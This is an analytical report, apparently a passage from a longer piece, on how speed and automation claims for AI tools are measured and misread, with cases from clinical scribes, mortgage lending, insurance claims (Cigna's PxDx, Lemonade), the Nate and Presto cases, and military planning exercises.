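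Reports of the same result can also differ widely. Nabla's *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025) presents the UCLA trial as a success for the company's product, while eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* emphasises that the gain was 23 seconds per note. Both descriptions are defensible, but only the second lets a hospital estimate its return on the purchase.

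Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that users also spent up to 16.6% less time on records after hours. Both are "up to" figures, so they give the best result, not the average. Chart closure time is also a turnaround time, which can improve without saving any work. If a doctor finishes a five-minute note at noon instead of at eight in the evening, the chart closes eight hours sooner, but the doctor has still worked for five minutes. Closing it sooner may help a colleague who sees the patient that afternoon.

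### Where the saved minutes went

Shorter visits are the least likely explanation. In Singapore, preparation, consultation and later writing together took 13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the scribe, the consultation took 11.5 minutes, leaving 2.2 for everything else, so at least 3 of the 5.3 minutes of documentation must have happened while the patient was in the room. Less typing during a conversation does not necessarily make it shorter. With the scribe, doctors looked at their patients for 77% of the consultation, compared with 70% without it.

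A study of simulated visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, shows a similar pattern with a larger percentage. Documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, which the study describes as a 69.1% reduction in documentation time. If everything else had taken as long as before, the visits would have been 28% shorter. The actual visits were somewhat shorter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Either the rest of the visit took longer or the study was too small to detect the gain.

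Some of the time may have gone to more patients. In the five-centre study, a clinician with 16 scheduled hours a week would save about 27 minutes in the electronic health record. If visits last half an hour, half an extra visit would use 15 of those minutes. But a study of 125 scribe users at the University of Chicago, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, found that clinicians spent less time on notes with no change in the number of visits, the length of appointments or after-hours documentation.

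Clinicians probably spent some of the time saved on documentation on other tasks in the record. In the five-centre study, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes, but total record time fell by only 13.4. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used part of the saving to answer messages, look at test results or check notes for accuracy. If they were checking the scribe's own drafts, the tool created that extra work.

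A hospital can also gain financially without treating many more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate $167 more revenue per adopter per month, and note that some of it may come from better documentation that supports billing for more complex visits. In the primary care programme reported by I.M. Matters, financial productivity was 12% higher by day 50, but neither this figure nor the revenue estimate measures time.

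At UW Health, the clearest saving was in the labour of virtual scribes, whom the AI largely replaced. The number of clinicians using them fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. A doctor who already had a scribe might save no time with the new tool, even though the hospital saves money.

An AI scribe can also create work for people who read the note later. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports on a study that found both effects. If a scribe saves the author one minute but makes the note take 15 seconds longer to read, the saving is gone once four colleagues have read it. Log studies that count only the author's documentation time would miss the added reading time.

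### Less burnout without much time saved

The strongest evidence that scribes help in some way other than saving time comes from UCLA, where burnout scores for both products improved by about 7% compared with the control group, although DAX saved no measurable time. In Wisconsin, burnout fell by 20%. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings were unlikely to fully explain the lower burnout found in earlier research.

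Clinicians may have felt better because they no longer had to remember details while listening or reconstruct a conversation at the end of the day. They also knew whether they had a scribe, and those who wanted one may have felt better partly because they got it. The UCLA researchers treated burnout as a secondary outcome and called for larger trials to confirm their burnout findings.

Lower burnout is worth paying for even if clinicians don't finish work earlier. Hospitals should report it separately from time saved, because a manager who mistakes it for free time may schedule more visits. An editorial quoted by The Medical Republic warned that adding visits could waste the benefit.

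### Drafted replies to patients

When software drafts replies to patients' messages, doctors have the extra step of reading the draft, which takes time even if they reject it. A language model writes the draft using the message and information from the patient's record. The doctor reads the message and the draft, decides whether to use the draft, edit it or write a new reply, and then sends the answer.

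In 2024, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues published an early study in *JAMA Network Open* of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. When AI drafted replies to patient messages, the physicians spent 21.8% more time reading and their replies were 17.9% longer, but the time they spent replying did not change significantly.

A Stanford study by Patricia Garcia and colleagues, published in the same journal that year, also found no significant time saving. Clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts, yet as with scribes, they felt the work was easier, reporting less workload and exhaustion.

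Low use of the drafts could explain the missing time saving. Suppose a draft takes 10 seconds to read and a usable one saves 40 seconds of typing. A doctor who uses one draft in five spends 50 seconds reading to save 40 seconds of typing. The doctor would have to use more than one in four to save time.

Both studies took place in 2023, and doctors may use drafts from newer models more often. The amount of editing would still matter, since research listed by 2 Minute Medicine linked physicians' edits to AI-drafted messages with differences in how much time responding took.

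The relevant measure for the patient is the time between sending a message and getting an answer. If the message waits six hours in the doctor's inbox, saving 30 seconds of typing makes almost no difference. A draft could shorten the wait much more if it led the doctor to answer between appointments instead of in the evening. To detect that, an evaluation would have to record when each message arrived and when the reply went out, as well as how long the doctor spent on the reply.

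## Loans: approval in minutes, closing in weeks

In March 2026, US home-purchase loans took an average of 36.8 days from application to closing, the day the borrower signs the mortgage. According to MBA NewsLink's *ICE Mortgage Monitor* (2026), that was the shortest average since Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a company whose software many lenders use, began tracking the figure in 2019. Yet lenders have advertised approval in minutes for over a decade. Rocket Mortgage, which Quicken Loans introduced in 2015, could approve an online application "in as little as eight minutes", according to *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018). Both figures can be accurate, because approval comes early in the process and many of the other stages depend on people outside the lender.

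### The stages of a mortgage

Suppose the baker from the first section lives in the US and has agreed to buy a house. The lender first verifies the baker's income, savings and debts. Automated underwriting software then compares the data with the rules of whoever will buy or insure the loan. Lenders often sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies. The software returns a result within minutes, but the approval usually comes with conditions, such as a newer tax return or an explanation for a large deposit. A human underwriter checks that the baker has met them.

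Meanwhile, an appraiser estimates what the house is worth, because the lender may have to sell it if the baker stops paying. A title company searches public records to confirm that the seller owns the house and that nobody else has a claim on it. Once all this is done, the lender sends the Closing Disclosure, a form with the final terms and costs, and the baker has three business days to read it before signing.

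| Stage | What determines its length | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Data verification | Borrower, employers and banks, or software if it can import the records | None |
| Automated underwriting | Software | None |
| Conditions | Borrower and human underwriter | None |
| Appraisal | Local appraiser, unless the lender can skip it | None |
| Title work | Title company and public records | None |
| Review of the Closing Disclosure | The law | 3 business days |
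| Closing and funding | Borrower, seller, lender and title company | 7 business days after the first cost estimate; for many refinances, 3 more before the payout |

Software makes the decision only in the second row. A slow stage outside the software can hold up a loan that the software approved weeks earlier. For example, if the appraiser finds a safety problem, the seller may have to repair the house before a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) can close, as Rocket Mortgage's *How long does it take for a mortgage to close?* explains.

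Some of the 36.8 days may also be time the parties chose. A purchase contract normally names a closing date, often a month or more away, and a seller who has nowhere to move before then gains nothing from a faster lender.

### The waits required by law

The lender has to send the baker a Loan Estimate, an early statement of the expected costs, within three business days of the application. The baker can't close until the seventh business day after the lender sends the estimate or three business days after receiving the Closing Disclosure, whichever is later. Cueto (2026) lists all three rules in *Debate around CFPB's proposed mortgage disclosure rule changes rumbles on*.

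If the baker applied on Monday, 1 June 2026, and the lender sent the estimate the same day, the loan could close on Tuesday, 9 June, at the earliest, since Saturdays count as business days for this purpose. The three-day wait can run inside the seven-day one if the Closing Disclosure arrives by Friday, 5 June. The legal minimum is therefore eight days. Even if every other stage took no time, the average purchase loan, which takes 36.8 days, could close at most 4.6 times faster.

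Refinancing, or replacing an existing mortgage with a new one, can take longer by law. The borrower usually has three business days after signing to cancel, and the lender can't pay out until those days have passed. A homeowner who signed on 9 June would get the money on 13 June at the earliest.

A late change can restart the three-day wait. For most loans, one trigger is a change of more than an eighth of a percentage point in the annual percentage rate, which combines interest and certain fees, according to *How to Comply with the Closing Disclosure's Three-day Rule*, a guide from ALTA, the title companies' trade association. A paperwork error that changes the rate by that much can delay the borrower longer than the automated credit decision took.

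Abolishing the waits would save less than eight days on a typical loan, because the seven-day wait passes while the appraiser and the underwriter are still working. The final three-day wait is more likely to delay closing. There is some evidence that the disclosure rules slowed lenders down when they took effect in October 2015. Fuster and colleagues found that processing times rose over the next few months even though applications fell, most likely, they thought, because lenders had to change their procedures. If so, the slowdown was temporary and doesn't show how much time the waits themselves add.

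The waits may change. According to Orrick's *CFPB seeks comment on potential changes to TRID* (2026), an executive order of March 2026 directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to consider replacing the fixed timing rules with a standard based on whether a change is material. The order also directed it to consider exempting many refinances from the right to cancel. By 11 August the CFPB had asked for comments but had not proposed a new rule. Peter Idziak, a mortgage lawyer whom Cueto quotes, expected revisions to help "probably more at the margins".

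Consumer groups want to keep the waits. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Response to CFPB's Request for Information Regarding Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), they argue that dishonest lenders used to promise one set of terms and present another at closing, when the borrower was under pressure to sign. These groups see the delay as part of the service and think removing it would make the process worse, even if loans closed faster.

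They also quote people in the industry who believe lenders already evade the rule. One commenter, apparently a title agent, wrote that lenders send an "initial/dummy" disclosure that rarely resembles the final one. This starts the three-day clock before the terms are settled, so the borrower loses the time to review them. These are individual complaints and don't show how common the practice is, but it would make a lender's closing times look better.

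### Advertised and measured times

ICE divides the 36.8 days at the rate lock, when the lender guarantees the borrower an interest rate for a limited period. The typical purchase loan took 11 days from application to rate lock and another 26 to closing. If instant approval saved the baker a full day, the loan would close in 35.8 days, 1.03 times as fast.

A quick approval can still have value before the loan pipeline starts, though this benefit isn't reflected in closing times. Sellers often want to see a pre-approval letter, a non-binding statement that a lender would probably finance the buyer. A buyer who can get one on Saturday evening can bid on Sunday, and may win a house they would otherwise have lost.

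Advertisements rarely specify which of these times they refer to. In 2023 the online lender Better Mortgage introduced its One Day Mortgage, which promised eligible customers a commitment letter within 24 hours. A commitment letter is firmer than a pre-approval, but it comes before the closing. Envoy Mortgage's online calculator, *On Time Closing*, estimates 23 days from the seller's acceptance of the offer to funding, assuming prompt paperwork and no delays.

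Tomo Mortgage's *Online Mortgage Close Time* gives the company's average as "as little as 12 to 21 days" and the industry's as 37. "As little as" normally introduces a best case, so a customer can't tell whether a typical Tomo loan closes within three weeks or only the quickest ones do. The page also gives an industry average of 42 days for 2025, which suggests a much larger recent improvement across the market than ICE's data show. By ICE's measure, purchase loans already averaged 37.3 days in March 2025, and comparing the same month in both years gives an improvement of half a day rather than five days.

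Half a day is a small gain for a year in which lenders were adopting AI tools, though the average could hide large improvements at a few lenders. Higher demand may also have offset some of any time saved by better software. MBA NewsLink reports that the value of refinances more than doubled over the year to the first quarter of 2026, which would tend to lengthen queues at lenders.

Checking individual lenders' claims requires the dates of each application and closing. US lenders report these under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, but the public data include only the year. Researchers inside the Federal Reserve System can see the exact dates, and four economists used them for the best study of the question so far.

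### Were technology-based lenders faster?

Fuster and colleagues classed a lender as technology-based if a borrower could get a pre-approval entirely online. They started applications with 135 large non-bank lenders and noted whether they could get a decision on the website or had to call a loan officer. They then used archived copies of the websites to find when each lender first qualified. Two lenders qualified in 2010 and 18 by 2017.

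The data covered nearly all US mortgages applied for between January 2010 and June 2016. Processing time ran from the day the lender received the application to the day the loan closed. The researchers compared loans in the same neighbourhood and month, and adjusted for the borrower's income, race and gender, the loan's size and type, the property type and whether there was a second applicant.

With these controls, technology-based lenders closed purchase loans 9.2 days sooner, against an average of 52 days for all lenders. They closed refinances 14.6 days sooner, against an average of 51 days. The advantage was roughly 20% across versions of the analysis, and Fuster and colleagues also give that figure in the published version of the paper (*The Review of Financial Studies*, 2019).

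Borrowers who send their papers promptly might prefer online lenders. The economists tested this by checking whether traditional lenders had become slower with the kinds of borrower most likely to go online, as they should have if they had lost their fastest customers. The effect was at most about 0.85 days, a tenth of the difference the economists were trying to explain. Technology-based lenders had also grown most in places where mortgages were already slow. However, the data contained no credit scores, so some difference between the borrowers may remain.

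Refinances closed sooner across the whole range, from the fastest to the slowest. For purchases, the time saved came mainly from having fewer very slow loans. This would make sense if lenders can prevent their own delays, such as a lost document, but can't make a seller or an appraiser move faster on an ordinary loan.

When applications across the country doubled, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders and 7.5 days longer at technology-based lenders. Monthly applications at their peak were almost three times as high as at their lowest, and the median processing time varied between 37 and 51 days. A lender that installed an AI tool at the end of a refinancing boom could therefore see its processing time fall by a week or more even if the tool had no effect. Automation may help most when lenders are overloaded, as with the brain scans at 95% load.

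Faster processing is not worth having if it comes from careless checks. One study of a lender's records found that, before the 2008 financial crisis, risky mortgages outside the government-backed system had the shortest processing times, and these loans later defaulted at very high rates. Fuster and colleagues looked for the same pattern in FHA loans, which mostly go to borrowers with small down payments and low credit scores. They counted a loan as defaulting if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind.

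Loans from technology-based lenders defaulted about 35% less often before adjustment and about 25% less often after adjustment for credit score, debt, down payment and other features. Automatic checks against original records may have caught more fraud, or these lenders may have attracted more reliable borrowers in ways the data did not show. Either way, the result counts against the idea that these lenders were fast because they were careless. The loans were made between 2013 and 2017, when house prices were rising, and the result might have been different in a recession.

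The study measured the whole business model, which combined online applications, imported records, document-reading software and centralised staff, and still used human underwriters. The 20% gap is therefore not the effect of a better credit model. The gap may be smaller today because traditional lenders have adopted many of the same tools.

### Importing records and skipping the appraisal

Much of the time a traditional lender takes to verify data is spent waiting. For example, the lender asks for two months of bank statements, the borrower finds them in the evening, one page is missing, and the lender has to ask again. With electronic records, the borrower gives the lender's software permission to fetch statements and tax returns directly. The software can then check whether deposits match the payslips and compare the application with employment and property records.

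Quicken Loans claimed in 2017 that importing income and asset information cut processing by 12 days on average. Fuster and colleagues could not tell how the company had calculated this, but noted that it was close to their own estimates. Cutting 12 days from their 52-day average would make the process 1.3 times faster. Speeding up a credit model that already answers in eight minutes could save at most eight minutes. The 12-day figure may overstate the benefit of importing records, which is easiest for people with one employer and one bank account, while self-employed borrowers may still have to send documents. Loans to the first group would probably have closed sooner anyway.

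An appraisal waiver removes a stage. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's software compares a house's price with estimates based on past appraisals and sales. If the price looks reasonable and the loan meets other requirements, the lender can skip the appraisal. Fuster and colleagues wrote in 2018 that home loans always required an appraisal, and suggested this was one reason technology had sped up refinances more than purchases. The rules have since loosened, and in early 2025 the two companies raised the limit for waivers on purchase loans from 80% to 90% of the home's value. Waivers still rely on a large store of appraisals done earlier.

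The number of days saved depends on what else is unfinished. Suppose the title work on the baker's house takes until day 16, the conditions until day 18 and the appraisal until day 20, all in parallel:

| Change | Ready to prepare the closing | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 20 | 0 |
| Imported records, conditions met by day 8 | Day 20 | 0 |
| Appraisal waiver | Day 18 | 2 |
| Both | Day 16 | 4 |

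Importing the records shortens that stage by ten days, but the baker's loan closes no sooner unless the appraisal is also waived, because closing still has to wait for the appraisal. With both changes, the closing date depends on how long the title company takes. Evaluating either tool alone would understate what the two can do together, while adding up the days saved at each stage would greatly overstate it.

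Skipping the appraisal also puts some buyers at a disadvantage. If an appraiser values a house below the agreed price, the buyer has a reason to renegotiate. A buyer whose lender uses a waiver must go without that second opinion or pay for it separately.

### Personal loans with no human involvement

An unsecured personal loan doesn't involve a house, so it needs no appraisal, title search or seller. Nearly every step between the request and the payment is the lender's own checking or deciding, so automation can shorten most of the process. If a human check of the documents takes two days and the bank transfer takes one, removing the human check cuts the total from three days to one.

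Upstart, a US company whose software assesses borrowers for banks and other lenders, reported that about nine in ten of its loans in 2024 were fully automated. Its annual report counts a personal loan as fully automated if Upstart required no human involvement from the first request for an interest rate to final funding. For car loans, the definition covers only the steps up to the signing of the loan agreement, so a loan can qualify even if someone has to handle the payment to the dealer afterwards.

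By this definition, Upstart measures the company's labour rather than the customer's time. A loan still counts as fully automated if the borrower takes three days to accept the offer, or signs on a Friday night and has to wait for the banks to open, since Upstart advertises payment as soon as the next business day.

The percentage also covers only completed loans, and most people who ask for a rate never take out a loan. Suppose the software offers loans to 50 people. It clears 30 of them at once, and all 30 borrow. The other 20 have to send documents for a person to review, and 15 give up. The lender makes 35 loans and can report that 86% were fully automated, although only 60% of the people with an offer were cleared automatically. To show how quickly customers get money, Upstart would have to publish the time from request to payment, including for those who had to send documents.

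### JPMorgan's 360,000 hours

The best-known claim about AI in lending is about reviewing contracts rather than approving loans. In February 2017, Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase was using a program called COIN, short for Contract Intelligence, to interpret commercial loan agreements. The headline said the software did in seconds what had taken lawyers 360,000 hours. According to the story, which FA Magazine republished as *JPMorgan Marshals An Army Of Developers To Automate Finance*, lawyers and loan officers together spent the 360,000 hours over a year, and the software took seconds to review documents.

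ABA Journal's *JPMorgan Chase uses tech to save 360,000 hours of annual work* adds that the bank had 12,000 new contracts a year. JPMorgan's annual report for 2016 describes extracting 150 pieces of information from each of those contracts, which took "as many as 360,000 hours per year" by hand. That is at most 30 hours per contract, or 12 minutes per piece of information, and about 180 full-time jobs.

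A fair comparison would use the same unit on both sides. If COIN took ten seconds per contract, which is only a guess, it would need 33 hours of computing a year, compared with 360,000 hours of human work. That would be a reduction by a factor of more than 10,000, but only if nobody checked the results. If a lawyer spent one hour checking each contract, people would work 12,000 hours a year, which would still cut the labour by a factor of 30.

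JPMorgan did not publish how many hours its staff still spent on these contracts after it introduced COIN, so the evidence does not show that all 360,000 hours were saved, as the *ABA Journal* headline implies. The bank also did not publish how it had estimated the original hours, how often the software made mistakes, or how much work it took to build and train.

It also gave no figure for how long a contract took to get through the process before and after COIN. Borrowers may not have noticed any difference, because the bank linked the software to errors in loan servicing, the administration of a loan after the bank has made it. If the contracts were reviewed at that stage, COIN could save JPMorgan years of labour without any company getting its loan sooner.

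## Insurance claims and online purchases: how much was automated

Like Upstart's count of fully automated loans, automation figures from companies in other industries are easy to misread. An insurer's fastest claim may be far from typical, and a human review may last about a second. In two cases that reached US authorities, companies reported high automation rates while people elsewhere allegedly did most or all of the work.

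### A claim paid in three seconds

In December 2016 Lemonade, a New York company that sells insurance through an app, settled a customer's claim for a stolen coat three seconds after receiving it. The company says that in that time its software compared the claim with the policy, ran 18 fraud checks, approved the payment and sent instructions to the bank. The three seconds do not include the time the customer took to fill in the claim or the time the bank took to move the money.

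Even if it were measured more fairly, this time would be a record, the shortest for any claim the company had handled. A company's shortest time tends to fall as it handles more claims, whether or not its software improves, and it gives a new customer little idea of how long a claim will take.

According to Lemonade's 2020 share prospectus, the software handled about a third of claims from start to finish, either paying or declining them without human involvement. A person did at least some of the work on the other two-thirds, and the three-second figure doesn't show how long that took. The claims the software handled alone were probably the easiest. A coat has a known price, but a burst pipe may require someone to inspect the walls, and a suspicious claim may require an investigator. If the software declines a claim and the customer objects, the insurer can count the claim as automated even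 though a person then has to deal with it.

In a February 2026 press release, Lemonade said of its business, "We process claims instantly". A customer could reasonably take this to mean that Lemonade pays every claim at once, but it might apply only to claims the software settles on its own.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a doctor at a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

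PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considered each acceptable. Software compares every claim covered by the system with this list. If the procedure and the diagnosis don't match, the software sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors for denial. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

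The average review time of 1.2 seconds comes from internal Cigna documents. ProPublica did not publish how it was calculated, but such an average is normally the total time divided by the number of cases. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials add up to 100 hours of doctors' time. A company spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. Three directors handled about 264,000 of them in the first two months of 2022. The busiest handled 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

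Doctors may have spent more than the 1.2-second average on some claims and less on others. If the description of doctors signing 50 claims in 10 seconds is accurate, those claims took only 0.2 seconds each, so other batches must have taken longer. At the average speed, a batch of 50 takes one minute, and a doctor could spend that whole minute on one unusual claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. In a later response reported by The Hospitalist, the company said it used the technology to check the coding of standard,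 low-cost procedures and pay doctors sooner.

The system could speed up approvals and still produce hasty denials. ProPublica could not determine what share of PxDx claims Cigna approved, so the 1.2-second figure covers only denials.

For some of these claims, the baseline was no review at all. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. Cigna estimated in a presentation that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. After Cigna added the test, patients whose claims it would previously have paid faced a denial and possibly an appeal.

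### What a review time can prove

A review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the patient's file. Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes, or 200 times as long, for a prior authorization (the advance approval that some expensive treatments require). Some medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job, according to a later ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation.

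A denial made after a short review may still be correct. If doctors carefully worked out in advance which tests are useless for which conditions, a claim that clearly breaks one of those rules may need little further thought. The danger is that a patient has a good reason for an exception that does not appear in the billing codes.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. In late June 2022, seven months after the test, an independent doctor reviewed the case and decided that the test had been medically necessary. Cigna eventually paid. This single case doesn't show how often independent doctors rejected such denials.

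A long review doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful either. As with hospital computer logs, a file can stay open while its reader is on the phone. A better test of quality would be to give independent doctors the full records for a random sample of denials, without telling them what Cigna had decided. The insurer could also add claims with known correct answers to the batches and count how many mistakes its reviewers caught. The same problem of judging care by review time arises when officers approve military targets in seconds, which the section on military planning covers.

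Appeals are a poor substitute for such a test, because many people pay a small bill rather than fight it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Even so, if 5% of 300,000 patients appealed and each appeal took a doctor four minutes, the appeals would take 1,000 hours, ten times as long as signing the original denials. This is only an illustration, since appeals may take more or less time than prior authorizations, and it leaves out the time spent by patients and their own doctors.

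### The lawsuit over PxDx

Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer, Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Software that checks claims against a list would normally count as an algorithm, though it need not involve AI.

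On 31 March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case, including all the plaintiffs' claims to recover benefits under that law. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. They may have had difficulty because patients can see so little of the process. Van Terheyden had never heard of PxDx when he received his letter, which carried a doctor's signature.

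In August 2026, both sides in the California lawsuit were still gathering evidence, so the court had not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one more plaintiff, leaving two who hope to represent a larger class of patients. According to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), from 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut.

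### Nate: an alleged automation rate of zero

Cigna's doctors appeared in the process under their own names, but the people doing the work at Nate, a shopping start-up in New York, were allegedly hidden. Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to let customers buy from any online shop with one tap. The app was supposed to use AI to select the right size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order.

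In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment. The indictment alleges that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed orders by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, filed a parallel civil case. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and no court has found the allegations to be true.

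The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that when an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved, Saniger replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% for the customers and websites Nate was targeting. These figures excluded failures for other reasons, such as a rejected credit card or an out-of-stock item. According to the SEC, contractors and other workers were placing virtually all orders by hand at the time. Saniger also allegedly told another investor that the average order took 10 seconds to process.

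In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising another $34 million, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero", according to the complaint. That autumn Nate began using bots for a significant portion of orders. The bots were simpler programs that could buy only from websites engineers had trained them on.

Trying the app would not necessarily have revealed this. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors, whose orders workers would complete promptly. An investor who taps "buy" and soon gets a confirmation can't tell whether a program or a person filled in the form, but records of each stage would have shown which. Nate tracked its automation rate on a dashboard, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret.

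Even if the allegations are true, many shoppers got what they wanted, since one tap saved them from filling in a form, whether software or a person did it for them. Investors had more to lose, because they could expect software to handle a million more orders at little extra cost, whereas manual work requires more people as orders increase. A call centre can also become a bottleneck. According to the indictment, as quoted by PhilSTAR Life, a natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog of orders and led Nate to open a second centre in Romania.

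*The First Real Test* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls this the first case over statements about AI to head towards trial rather than a settlement. As of 11 June 2026, pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, with a conference to follow on 5 November. The civil case had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve the papers on Saniger in Spain.

### Presto: no restaurant staff, but other people

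Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system had "non-intervention" rates above 95%, and in other presentations it reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99%. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) found that these rates counted orders completed without help from restaurant staff, even if people elsewhere had helped.

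In the first version of Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, software transcribed the customer's speech for a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India, who entered the order. Software then turned the confirmation into speech for the customer. The system could not process an order without the worker. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders through at least the end of that year.

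Before September 2022, all of Presto's voice units used another company's technology, and some of the published rates came from that supplier. The SEC did not determine how many of those orders needed human help. It objected that Presto had not told investors whose technology had produced the rates, and noted that Presto had not independently verified them.

| Company and period | What investors heard | What the authorities say happened | Legal status |
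|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, February 2020 | 93–97% success, above 99% for target customers | People placed virtually all orders | Allegation, which Saniger contests |
| Presto's own technology, September 2022 to May 2023 | More than 95% "non-intervention" | Off-site workers entered every order | Finding in a settlement, neither admitted nor denied |

A restaurant owner might reasonably care about Presto's measure, because an employee who no longer takes orders can prepare food instead. The off-site workers matter to an investor because someone has to pay them for every hour they work. Presto's executives recognised the ambiguity, and in October 2022 one advised colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it wrongly implied that nobody was supervising the system.

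The case against the company ended in a settlement that involved no payment, according to *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025). A week before the SEC issued its order in January 2025, Presto (2025) announced the sale of its assets to a group of investors who planned to run the business as a private company.

### Automation rate and exception time

Customers' average wait depends not only on the automation rate, the share of cases completed without a person, but also on the exception time, the average end-to-end time for the cases that do need a person. If a is the automation rate, t is the average time for an automated case and E is the exception time, the average time for all cases is:

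T = a × t + (1 − a) × E

Suppose an insurer's software settles 40% of claims in 10 seconds, while the other 60% take five days. The average is 0.4 × 10 seconds plus 0.6 × 5 days, or three days and four seconds. The median is five days, because more than half of the claims take that long. The insurer could still truthfully advertise that it settles some claims in 10 seconds.

Making the software ten times faster would cut the average by 3.6 seconds. Shortening the exceptions from five days to four would cut it by 14.4 hours. Neither the automation rate nor the exception time is enough on its own, as other combinations show:

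| Automation rate | Exception time | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 days | 3 days |
| 40% | 10 days | 6 days |
| 90% | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 90% | 30 days | 3 days |

The average wait is the same in the first and last rows, even though the last row's 90% rate is much higher than the first row's 40%. Customers might still prefer one insurer to the other, because most of the first insurer's customers wait five days, while one in ten of the last insurer's customers waits a month.

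The size of the improvement also depends on how long the automated claims took before the insurer bought the software. If every claim took five days, a new average of three days is a 40% reduction. But the old average would also be five days if 40% of claims were easy and took two days, while the rest were hard and took seven. If the software settles only the easy claims, and does so immediately, while the hard ones still take seven days, the new average is 4.2 days, a reduction of just 16%. The average for claims handled by staff would rise from five days to seven, although no claim had become slower. The hard claims could also speed up because staff would have fewer files in the queue, unless the insurer cut the number of staff too.

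Mistakes in the automated cases can cancel out the whole gain. If 5% of automated claims at the earlier example's insurer, which averages three days per claim, ended in appeals lasting seven months, or about 210 days, those appeals would involve only 2% of all claims. They would still raise the average by 4.2 days, to 7.2 days, although an insurer that measured only the time to the first decision would report three days. The 5% is Cigna's estimate of the appeal rate, and seven months is roughly how long van Terheyden's case took, which may not be typical.

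## Military planning exercises: what the speed comparisons counted

Borrowers and policyholders can check a speed claim against the date they received their money, but outsiders have no such date for military planning. Many of the published figures also come from exercises, where a plan may lead to no action. Two US examples are the Air Force's DASH experiments, in which software and staff proposed plans for the same kinds of problem, and the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which led to the claim that 20 people had matched a team of more than 2,000.

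### How the DASH experiments worked

In 2025, the Air Force ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) with air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the procedure. Crews first worked through a simulated scenario with their usual tools to provide a baseline. Software companies watched them, wrote AI tools to help with the same decision, and improved the tools with the crews' advice. The crews then used the tools in similar scenarios.

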